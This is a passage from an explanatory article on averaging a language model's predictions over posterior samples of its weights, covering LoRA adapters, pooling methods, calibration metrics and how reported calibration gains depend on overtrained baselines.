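# Averaging a language model's predictions over a posterior of weights, and what it does for calibration

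## Background: one set of weights or many

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Its predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the network predicts its training text well. Developers normally keep only the setting of the weights on which training ends, called a point estimate, and use it for every prediction. But many other settings fit a finite training set about as well, and their predictions differ on new inputs. Posterior averaging, also known as Bayesian model averaging, draws several of these settings, runs each on the same input and averages the resulting probabilities. Its users hope this improves calibration, so that answers given 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

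### From logits to confidence

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it computes one real number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_V$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

On a multiple-choice question, an experimenter can keep only the logits of the letters A to D and apply softmax to those four. Logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1 become probabilities of about 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, so the model's answer is A, with 64% confidence. Most experiments on posterior averaging in language models use letters or True/False this way, because the right answer and the probability the model gave it are then unambiguous.

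A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days given a 20% chance, and so on. If it rains on only half of the 70% days, the forecaster is overconfident at that level. Neural networks are often overconfident too. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues compared an early image classifier, LeNet, with a later and deeper one, a ResNet. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the ResNet's average confidence was well above its accuracy.

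Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that a model could ignore the context, always predict each token with its overall frequency in the language, and be perfectly calibrated. Such a model would be useless, like a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning. A calibration score therefore means little without a measure of accuracy.

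A probability can stay away from 0 and 1 for two quite different reasons. After the words "the coin landed on", no amount of training will settle whether "heads" or "tails" comes next. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, randomness in the outcome itself. After "the capital of Burkina Faso is" there is only one right continuation, and a model that spreads its probability over several cities lacks information that more data or a better model could supply. That is epistemic uncertainty. For next-token prediction, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues write the split as a decomposition of the model's average loss, where $p_x$ is the true distribution of the next token after context $x$ and $q_x$ is the model's prediction:

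$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_x\, H(p_x) + \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}(p_x \,\|\, q_x)$$

The first term is the entropy of the true distribution, which remains in the loss even for a perfect model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction is from the true distribution and is zero only when the two match. In a calibrated model, the second term is the epistemic part of the loss.

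*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) defines epistemic uncertainty as ignorance about which setting of the weights generated the data, which enough data would remove. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a wider definition that also includes the error of a network too small to represent the truth under any setting of its weights. A distribution over weights can capture only the narrower kind of uncertainty.

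### A distribution over weights

Write $\theta$ for all the weights together and $D$ for the training data. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The prior $p(\theta)$ is a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data, usually a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood $p(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the training data. For a language model, this is the product of the probabilities it gives to each correct token. The posterior $p(\theta \mid D)$ combines the two, so it is high for weights that fit the data and that the prior does not rule out. The denominator $p(D)$ is a constant that makes the posterior integrate to one.

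None of this is far from ordinary training. With a Gaussian prior of precision $\lambda$ (the inverse of its variance), taking logarithms gives

$$-\log p(\theta \mid D) = -\sum_n \log p(y_n \mid x_n, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \text{const}$$

The sum is the usual training loss, and the next term is weight decay, the common penalty on large weights. Standard training with weight decay therefore already searches for the most probable weights under a posterior, then discards the rest of the distribution.

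Posterior averaging keeps the rest by integrating over it. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s)$$

Here $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_S$ are posterior samples, each a complete setting of the weights. If three samples assign probabilities of 95%, 70% and 45% to the letter B, the averaged prediction for B is 70%. In its basic form, the method needs $S$ passes through the network for each input, while a point estimate needs one.

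Averaging the predictions differs from averaging the weights and then predicting once, because the network is not linear in its weights. For example, suppose a toy model with a single weight $w$ gives "yes" the probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$. Two posterior samples, $w=0$ and $w=4$, give predictions of 50% and 98%, which average to 74%. The average of the two weights is 2, which gives a prediction of 88%. In this example, averaging the weights produces the more confident prediction.

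In real networks, averaging predictions over sampled weights can give much better calibration than predicting from the mean weights. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) learned a Gaussian distribution over each network's weights, then tested the network both ways, using 64 samples for the average. For one small image classifier, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.152 at the mean weights and 0.021 with averaged predictions, while accuracy rose only from 74.5% to 75.1%. A method that learns a distribution over weights but predicts from its mean may therefore miss most of the calibration benefit.

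Drawing many answers from one model still uses only one set of weights. If the model puts 90% on answer B, a thousand draws will return B about 900 times, even if B is wrong. The softmax already gives that 90%, so the draws add no information. Repeated sampling does add something when the model writes out its reasoning first, since different chains of reasoning can end in different answers, and self-consistency takes the most common one. But all the chains come from the same weights. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) classes self-consistency among the methods that consider only uncertainty in a model's outputs and cannot probe uncertainty in its parameters.

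### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

The constant $p(D)$ in Bayes' rule is hard to compute because it is an integral of likelihood times prior over every possible setting of the weights. For neural networks, this integral has no formula. Brute force is infeasible too, since trying ten values for each of only a hundred weights would mean evaluating $10^{100}$ settings.

Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids computing the normalizing constant. It moves through the space of weights by rules that need only the product of likelihood and prior, and over a long enough run it visits settings in proportion to their posterior probability. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran the method as faithfully as they could on networks that were small even then, including a 20-layer image classifier and a classifier of film reviews. They spread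 the work over 512 of Google's TPU chips. A single posterior sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, whereas large language models are trained on most of their pretraining text a few times at most. The averaged predictions clearly beat standard training, but nobody, including the experimenters, proposed this as a practical method.

Sampling has become faster since then. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, argue that with a good starting point, drawing the samples now takes about as long as the initial training. They concede that current uses typically involve only millions of parameters, although they expect the methods to scale. So for a model with billions of weights, the samples in the formula come from an approximation to the posterior. A disappointing result may be due to a poor approximation, a poor prior or a real limit of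 averaging, and it is hard to tell which.

### From recurrent networks to adapters

The early work on language predates today's architecture and used recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. Gan, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning of Recurrent Neural Networks for Language Modeling*, added random noise to the training steps so that the weights kept moving around the posterior instead of settling. They saved settings along the way and averaged the predictions. In one comparison on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts held-out text) was 120.5 with ordinary training, 122.1 with noise alone, 114.9 with averaging alone, and 109.4 with both, so the noise helped only when combined with averaging. Fortunato, Blundell and Vinyals (2017), in *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks*, also beat standard recurrent networks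 on a language modelling benchmark, by fitting a simple distribution over the weights during training.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, proved harder. In *Bayesian Layers*, Tran, Dusenberry and colleagues (2018) demonstrated their software by fitting a 5-billion-parameter Bayesian transformer for machine translation on 512 TPU cores, which showed that size alone did not rule out the approach. In *Bayesian Transformer Language Models for Speech Recognition*, Xue, Yu and colleagues (2021) improved perplexity from 41.5 to 40.7 by putting a distribution over part of the first of six blocks, but doing the same in all six raised it to 74.5. They predicted from the mean weights to save computation, so their figures do not test averaging. In *Pathologies in priors and inference for Bayesian transformers*, Cinquin, Horn and colleagues (2021) tried several approximate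 posteriors over the weights of small transformers and found no improvement over ordinary training in fit or calibration. On handwritten digits, one common approximation fell to 10% accuracy, which is chance. They attributed the poor results partly to the priors. The best pretraining result came later, when Shen and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with up to 773 million parameters. Their optimiser lowered perplexity from 13.0 to 12.6 with nearly the same computation as the usual one.

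By then most researchers had turned from pretraining to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a particular task. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) gave the reasons in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*. Pretraining data are so plentiful that they leave less uncertainty about the weights, and large pretrained models are already reasonably well calibrated. Fine-tuning datasets may hold only a few thousand examples, and models tuned on them often become badly overconfident. Fine-tuning also takes little enough computation to leave room for more. Consistent with this account, Samplawski and colleagues later found that the Bayesian methods and ordinary fine-tuning converged to similar performance on a commonsense reasoning task as the training set grew.

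Fine-tuning also offered a much smaller set of weights to be uncertain about. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, had proposed low-rank adaptation, which leaves the pretrained weight matrices frozen and trains a small correction to each of the chosen ones. For a frozen matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted layer turns its input $x$ into

$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A x$$

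where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the size of the correction. The rank $r$ is small, often 8. $B$ starts at zero, so at first the adapter changes nothing. The design rests on a hypothesis that the change a task requires has low rank even though the weight matrices do not, and in the LoRA experiments tuning this way did about as well as tuning all the weights.

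In Llama-2 7B, the 7-billion-parameter Meta model that Yang and colleagues used, a square matrix in the attention layers has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, about 16.8 million. A rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Adapting three such matrices in each of the model's 32 layers would take 6.3 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the whole model and in line with the roughly 6 million that Yang and colleagues give. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 would fill about 354 gigabytes, against 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. A hundred posterior samples of that model, stored as adapters, would also need about 354 gigabytes.

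With $\Delta = (A, B)$ for the adapter weights, the predictive integral becomes

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, W_0, \Delta)\, p(\Delta \mid D)\, d\Delta$$

and $D$ is now the fine-tuning data alone. Six million dimensions still rule out an exact answer. A full table of how the loss curves in every pair of directions, which a Gaussian approximation would ideally use, has 36 trillion entries, so the methods in use simplify further.

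The drawback of the smaller integral is that $W_0$ has no distribution, so every posterior sample shares the same pretrained weights. If pretraining left the model with a wrong fact and the fine-tuning data don't cover it, the samples will tend to repeat the error, and their average will be about as confident as any one of them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make the general point that an error common to all members of an ensemble cannot show up as disagreement between them.

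## What averaging does to a prediction

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and three posterior samples give A probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.30. Their average is 0.73. Whichever answer is right, 0.73 scores better than the average of the three samples' scores, and the proof doesn't use Bayesian statistics. Whether 0.73 is well calibrated is a separate question that depends mostly on how overconfident the samples were.

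### Why the average loses less than its members

The log loss on a question is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer, measured in nats. If A is right, the three samples have losses of 0.01, 0.11 and 1.20 nats, which average 0.44, while the averaged prediction has a loss of 0.31. If B is right, the samples have losses of 4.61, 2.30 and 0.36, which average 2.42, while the averaged prediction has a loss of 1.31.

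Other numbers would give the same ordering. The function $-\log p$ is convex, meaning that its graph bends upwards, and for a convex function the value at an average is never more than the average of the values. This is Jensen's inequality. With $p_s$ for the probability that sample $s$ gives to the right answer,

$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_s\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \big(-\log p_s\big)$$

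The two sides are equal only if every sample gives the right answer the same probability. Since the inequality holds on each question, it also holds for the average over a test set. *Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) points out that the pooled prediction therefore beats a randomly chosen sample on average and always beats the worst one.

Adding samples helps for the same reason. The average of four predictions is also the average of the four averages you get by leaving out one prediction at a time, so by Jensen's inequality the expected loss cannot rise as more samples are added from the same distribution. But the returns diminish quickly. For independent samples with similar predictions, a correction that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use implies that $S$ samples achieve about $(S-1)/S$ of the reduction available from infinitely many, so two samples give about half of the reduction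 and ten give about 90%.

The average can do worse than the best sample. If one sample gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 on every question and another gives it 0.50, the average gives it 0.70, for a loss of 0.36 nats. That is better than the samples' mean loss of 0.40 but much worse than the better sample's 0.11. An average of $S$ samples gives the right answer at least $1/S$ of the probability that the best sample gives it, so its loss is at most $\log S$ higher than the best sample's, or 1.10 nats for three samples.

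Jensen's inequality doesn't guarantee that the average beats the point estimate, which is usually the comparison a developer cares about. In many methods the samples scatter around the finished weights, which can make each sample worse than the point estimate. Suppose the point estimate has a loss of 0.40 nats and the samples have an average loss of 0.60. If pooling reduces that by 0.10, the averaged prediction has a loss of 0.50, which is consistent with Jensen's inequality but still worse than the point estimate.

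The argument doesn't apply to accuracy, because a score of right or wrong is not a convex function of the probabilities. If three samples give the right answer to a two-choice question probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, two of them choose correctly, but the average of all three is 0.40, so the pooled prediction is wrong. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that the effect of disagreement on this kind of score depends on how the right answers are distributed.

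### Averaging probabilities or averaging logits

Averaging the probabilities themselves is called arithmetic pooling. Statisticians who combine human experts' forecasts call it the linear opinion pool, and *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of that field, dates it back at least to 1961. The main alternative is geometric pooling, which averages the log probabilities and rescales the result:

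$$q^{G}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log p_s(y)\Big)$$

Here $p_s(y)$ is the probability that sample $s$ gives to answer $y$, and $Z$ makes the pooled probabilities sum to one. Averaging the logits and then applying softmax gives the same result. In the example, the three samples' odds on A are 99 to 1, 9 to 1 and 3 to 7, and their geometric mean is about 7.3 to 1, a probability of 0.88.

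| | Average over the three samples | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Loss if A is right (nats) | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Loss if B is right (nats) | 2.42 | 1.31 | 2.11 |

The ensemble spread is the members' average loss minus the pool's loss. For the arithmetic pool it is 0.13 nats if A is right and 1.11 if B is right. For the geometric pool it is 0.31 nats either way, because the pool's loss on $y$, $-\log q^G(y)$, equals the members' average loss on $y$ plus $\log Z$. The spread is therefore $-\log Z$ for every $y$. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prefer the geometric spread as a measure of disagreement because it can be computed without knowing the right answer. Wood and colleagues proved decompositions of this kind for a broad range of losses, each with its own natural way of pooling. The natural pool is the ordinary mean for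 squared error and the normalised geometric mean for log loss.

Geometric pooling gives extreme predictions more weight than arithmetic averaging does. Sampled predictions of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.50 average to 0.83 arithmetically but pool to 0.96 geometrically. The posterior predictive distribution is an arithmetic average, so geometric pooling does not follow Bayes' rule. Below, "averaging" means arithmetic averaging unless stated otherwise.

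The pool's loss equals the members' average loss minus the spread, so training the members to disagree helps only if it raises the spread more than it raises their average loss. For this reason, Wood and colleagues warn against maximising diversity for its own sake. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small character-level language models with a penalty for agreement. The spread rose at every model size, but the members got worse, which largely cancelled the gain.

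### Confidence falls where the samples disagree

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. For two answers it runs from zero, when one of them has all the probability, to 0.69 nats at fifty-fifty. The entropy of the averaged prediction in the example is 0.58, while the three samples' own entropies average 0.33. The difference is the mutual information:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H(p_s) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathrm{KL}(p_s \,\|\, \bar p)$$

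where $\bar p$ is the averaged prediction. Here it is 0.25 nats. The second form shows that it can never be negative, and that it is zero only when all the samples make the same prediction. For samples that differ only a little, it is nearly equal to the geometric spread.

Mutual information also distinguishes between cases that have the same average. If ten samples all give A a probability of 0.50, the average is 0.50 and the mutual information is zero. If five give A a probability near 1 and five near 0, the average is still 0.50, but the mutual information is close to 0.69, the maximum for two answers. More training data might resolve the conflict between the confident predictions in the second case, which is why researchers use mutual information to choose which examples to label next.

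Averaging affects stated confidence, the probability of the chosen answer, slightly differently. If all the samples choose the same answer, the averaged prediction's confidence equals the mean of theirs. It falls below that mean only when some samples choose a different answer. In the example, two samples choose A with confidences of 0.99 and 0.90, and one chooses B with a confidence of 0.70. Their mean confidence is 0.86, but the averaged prediction's confidence is 0.73.

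Temperature scaling lowers confidence without using the disagreement between posterior samples. It divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, which is fitted on held-out data. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising the temperature raises the entropy of any classifier's prediction, unless the prediction is already uniform. It also shows that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits guaranteed to leave the chosen answer unchanged. Suppose a point estimate gives 0.90 on two yes-or-no questions. A temperature of 2 turns both into 0.75. If three posterior samples all give 0.90 on the first question, but give 0.99, 0.90 and 0.30 on the second, averaging leaves the first at 0.90 and lowers the second to 0.73.

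Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, made temperature scaling more flexible by fitting separate temperatures for predictions of low, medium and high confidence. Even this version treats two questions alike if the model gives them the same probabilities. Averaging over several samples of the weights can give the two questions different probabilities, and it can also change which answer is most probable. This is the main theoretical reason to use several samples, but it only helps if the samples disagree on the questions where the model is more likely to be wrong. Later comparisons with temperature scaling test whether they do.

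### Errors that all the samples share

Suppose that A is right and the three samples give B probabilities of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, which average to 0.98. The averaged prediction has a loss of 3.91 nats, which is lower than the samples' mean loss of 4.01, as Jensen's inequality guarantees. The mutual information is below 0.002 nats, so the question looks easy by every measure of disagreement, even though all three samples strongly favor the wrong answer.

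Ravanbakhsh and colleagues express the problem as a split of the loss. Write $\bar L$ for the members' average loss, $L_{\text{pool}}$ for the loss of their pooled prediction and $E$ for the loss that remains even for a perfect model. Then

$$\bar L - E = (\bar L - L_{\text{pool}}) + (L_{\text{pool}} - E)$$

The left side is the loss due to the members' ignorance. The first term on the right is the ensemble spread, which appears as disagreement among the members and is removed by pooling. The second is the error that remains after pooling, and the samples' predictions don't indicate its size. For groups of models pretrained separately from different random seeds, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that the spread is only 5% to 15% of the total, with higher shares in larger models. These estimates depend on the value of $E$, which nobody knows exactly, but most of the error seems to be common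 to all the members even when they share no weights.

This also means that mutual information can miss some epistemic uncertainty. A sample may have high entropy because the network is too small or the data never covered the topic. If all the samples have this gap, it raises their average entropy, where it can't be distinguished from randomness in the outcome. Average entropy is therefore not always a measure of randomness alone, though people often read it that way and treat mutual information as all of the epistemic uncertainty.

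### When averaging makes calibration worse

Ranjan and Gneiting showed in *Combining probability forecasts* (2010) that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated, as long as at least two of them have nonzero weight.

Averaging two calibrated forecasts can produce an underconfident one, as an example with two weather forecasters shows. Rain falls on half of all days. Each forecaster has one instrument that is right 80% of the time, and the two instruments err independently. Each forecaster therefore gives an 80% or 20% chance of rain and is perfectly calibrated. They agree on 68% of days. On those days the instruments are right 94% of the time, but the average still gives only 80% to the outcome both forecasters favor, so it is underconfident. On the other days the average is 50%, which is correct.

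Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, give a formula for the size of the effect with two possible outcomes. Let $Y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the probability that a model gives it. Their score is

$$\mathrm{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-p)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big]$$

The first term is the squared error that the model actually makes, and the second is the squared error it would make if its probabilities were correct. The score is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. Now let $V$ be the variance of the samples' probabilities on a question. Averaging lowers the actual squared error by $V$ and raises $p(1-p)$ by $V$, so

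$$\mathrm{DC}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathrm{DC}(p_s) - 2\,\mathbb{E}[V]$$

Averaging always lowers the overconfidence score, and lowers it more when the samples disagree more. This brings the average close to calibration if the samples start out overconfident by about the size of the drop, but moves it further from calibration if their score starts at zero or below.

Wu and Gales reach the same conclusion by comparing the pool's accuracy with that of its members. Pooled confidence never exceeds the members' mean confidence, which equals their mean accuracy when they are calibrated. So if a pool of calibrated members is more accurate than its members are on average, which is a common reason for building one, its accuracy must exceed its confidence. When Wu and Gales calibrated the members of several ensembles of image classifiers, the pooled predictions were underconfident.

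The effect also occurs without separately trained networks. Rahaman and Thiery also tested two approximations to the posterior that need less compute, again on image classifiers. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weight settings that training passes through, and Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units at prediction time. They trained the networks on blends of pairs of images, a technique called mixup that tends to leave networks underconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, averaging raised the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.3 to 5.5 percentage points with SWAG and from 4.9 to 9.1 with dropout.

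Averaging can improve calibration on one dataset and worsen it on another. In *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues trained 16 LoRA adapters on one frozen image transformer and averaged their predictions. On photographs of skin lesions, averaging reduced the calibration gap from 0.085 for a single adapter to 0.037. On CIFAR-100, where a single adapter was already well calibrated, averaging raised the gap from 0.014 to 0.035, even though log loss fell from 0.67 to 0.59 and accuracy rose from 79.6% to 82.5%. For many purposes that was still an improvement, but the log loss alone would not have shown that the stated confidences had become less accurate.

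The reported gain from averaging a language model's predictions depends partly on how overconfident the baseline was. For next-token predictions by 23 pretrained models from the Pythia and Qwen families, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured average gaps between confidence and accuracy of only 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. Many fine-tuned models are overconfident, which gives averaging more to correct. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, notes that the apparent advantage of deep ensembles, which average separately trained networks, narrows once the members are properly calibrated.

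### What the Bayesian guarantee requires

There is a stronger argument for posterior averaging than Jensen's inequality. Suppose the true weights are a random draw from the prior, and the data are a random draw from the likelihood under those weights. Given the training data $D$, the answer to a new question $x$ then really does have the distribution $p(y \mid x, D)$. Any other prediction $q$ has an expected log loss of

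$$H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, D)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, D)\,\|\,q\big)$$

which is smallest when $q$ is the posterior predictive distribution itself. Under these conditions no other use of the same data does better on average, and the averaged prediction is calibrated too.

This is consistent with the underconfidence result. If the average has a score of zero in Rahaman and Thiery's formula, the individual samples must have a mean score of $2\,\mathbb{E}[V]$, so they are overconfident by exactly the amount that averaging removes. Each sample makes predictions as if its own weights were certainly the true ones. But this balance requires the right prior, the right likelihood and the exact posterior, none of which is available for a language model.

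Researchers usually choose a Gaussian prior for convenience, and Rahaman and Thiery describe designing sensible priors as an open problem. The likelihood assumes that some setting of the trainable weights generated the data, but people wrote the text and labelled the answers. Even when no setting is correct, the posterior can concentrate around the best available one as data accumulate. The samples' predictions then become more similar, but the remaining error does not shrink.

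The posterior is also approximate. Rahaman and Thiery argue that any method that explores the weights step by step will reach only a tiny fraction of the settings with high posterior probability. They add that this may matter less than it seems, because many of the unexplored settings are rearrangements of the same network and give essentially the same predictions.

Researchers depart from exact Bayesian averaging when something else works better. Some deliberately sharpen the posterior, which is then called "cold". In *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference*, Dold, Sommer and colleagues (2026) trained a continuous curve of adapters for Qwen2.5-7B and averaged the predictions at evenly spaced points along it. Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the curve would weight each point by the likelihood of the training data there, but they found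 that weighting the points equally gave the most robust results across datasets. Their explanation is that training had already fitted the curve to those data, so likelihood weights would count the same evidence twice and remove much of the disagreement between points that the curve was meant to provide.

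## How calibration gains are measured

Averaging lowers a model's confidence, which improves calibration only if the drop is about the right size. To check this, researchers compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on questions with known answers.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The experimenter sorts $N$ test answers into $M$ bins by confidence, most often 15 bins of equal width, and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

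$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 two-choice questions. It assigns 95% confidence to 60 of its answers, of which 45 (75%) are correct, and 65% confidence to the other 40, of which 24 (60%) are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of the questions gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

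Most papers also report the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the log loss averaged over the test set, and some report the Brier score:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_n(y_n) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(c_n - a_n)^2$$

Here $p_n(y_n)$ is the probability of the right answer to question $n$, $c_n$ is the model's confidence in the answer it chose, and $a_n$ is 1 if that answer was right and 0 otherwise. (With more than two choices, the full Brier score sums the squared errors over all of them.) Both are proper scoring rules, which *U-Calibration* (2023) describes as giving a forecaster an incentive to state the true probability. Under the Brier score, if an event has probability $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the expected penalty is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$, which is smallest at $q = p$.

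ECE gives no such incentive. The table scores the same 100 answers under three ways of stating confidence.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on 60 answers, 65% on 40 | 0.14 | 0.234 | 0.744 |
| 69% on every answer | 0 | 0.214 | 0.619 |
| 75% on 60 answers, 60% on 40 | 0 | 0.209 | 0.607 |

The second model gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, so its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Its ECE is as good as the third model's, but the third model has a better Brier score and NLL. The first model is right 69% of the time, but its NLL is worse than the 0.693 of a coin flip because each of its 15 wrong answers at 95% confidence adds 3.0 nats to the total loss.

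Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that replacing every prediction with the average of those predictions never increases the measured ECE, whatever the outcomes. They propose replacing ECE with a measure that uses two bins with a randomly placed boundary, and show that stating the true probabilities minimises its expected value.

The proper scores have the opposite weakness, since a model can achieve a low NLL or Brier score through high accuracy rather than good calibration (*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, 2025). They also depend on how difficult the questions are. By a formula in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), always stating the correct base rate gets a Brier score of 0.25 on coin flips but 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time. These scores are therefore useful for comparing methods on the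 same dataset, and ECE then helps to show whether a gain came from calibration.

### Bins, test sets and seeds

A small test set makes a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose 30 answers fall into a bin where the model states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time in the long run. The number of correct answers varies around 21 with a standard deviation of 2.5, so the bin shows an average gap of about 7 percentage points. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so gaps in different bins cannot cancel. ARC-Challenge, a common test in this field, has only 299 evaluation questions. If these were spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of several percentage points. The noise is smaller for fine-tuned models that put most of their answers in the top bins.

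Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, ran a million simulations of a perfectly calibrated classifier and found that ECE with 15 equal-width bins was systematically large. The bias is worst for well-calibrated models, which makes it hard to tell the best methods apart. It also depends on accuracy. For a squared version of ECE, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the bias shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%, so the more accurate of two equally calibrated models can appear better calibrated.

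Wide bins make the expected calibration error (ECE) look too low, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the size of the test set, and that bins holding equal numbers of answers give less bias than bins of equal width. Their estimator keeps adding bins while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. They used both this estimator and standard ECE to choose among three recalibration methods for ten image classifiers. Standard ECE picked the same method as their best estimate of the true error for three classifiers, and the new estimator did so for seven. *V-ECE* (2026) instead fits a correction to the model's confidences on some of the data and measures how much it helps on held-out data. A badly fitted correction can then only lower the estimated error.

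ECE also varies between training runs. *BLoB* (2024), which compares several Bayesian methods for adapters, reports an ECE of 21.8% ± 13.0 points across runs for an older method, Bayes by Backprop, on one dataset. Even a small spread across seeds can mislead, because every run uses the same test questions and the spread therefore doesn't include variation from the choice of questions. Results can also differ widely between laboratories. On ARC-Easy, Yang and colleagues reported an ECE of 5.4% for their method, Laplace-LoRA, while the rerun in *BLoB* gave 33.3%. The rerun used twice the learning rate, but ordinary fine-tuning scored about the same in both papers.

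### Reductions from an overtrained baseline

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports reductions of up to 84% in ECE and 76% in NLL. Each figure comes from the most favorable comparison, and any percentage reduction depends on how bad the baseline was.

*BLoB* learns a Gaussian distribution over one of the two matrices in each LoRA adapter, then averages the predictions from ten samples. In the main experiment, every model trained for 5,000 steps with four examples per step. That is about 31 passes through Winogrande-small, which has only 640 training examples, and about two through the larger BoolQ. A second experiment gave every dataset five passes and doubled the learning rate.

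| Dataset and training | NLL, ordinary fine-tuning | NLL, averaged | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small, about 31 passes | 3.17 | 0.63 | 80% |
| Winogrande-small, 5 passes | 0.82 | 0.65 | 21% |
| BoolQ, about 2 passes | 0.32 | 0.31 | 3% |
| BoolQ, 5 passes | 0.67 | 0.31 | 54% |

The averaged model scores almost the same however long training lasts, so nearly all of the change in the percentages comes from the baseline. Robustness to overtraining is an advantage, especially if there are no spare data for deciding when to stop. But an 80% reduction is little evidence of how good the final probabilities are. On Winogrande-small the averaged model was right 69% of the time. A model with the same accuracy that gave its chosen answer a probability of 69% on every question would have an NLL of 0.62, slightly better than the averaged model's 0.63.

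Choosing the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy does not always correct the baseline's overconfidence. When Yang and colleagues did this, ordinary fine-tuning had a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.54 on ARC-Easy, compared with 1.26 without a validation set. On Winogrande-small, the NLL was still 2.75, because accuracy can hold steady or improve while the model grows badly overconfident. A fairer baseline would stop when the validation NLL is lowest.

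### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

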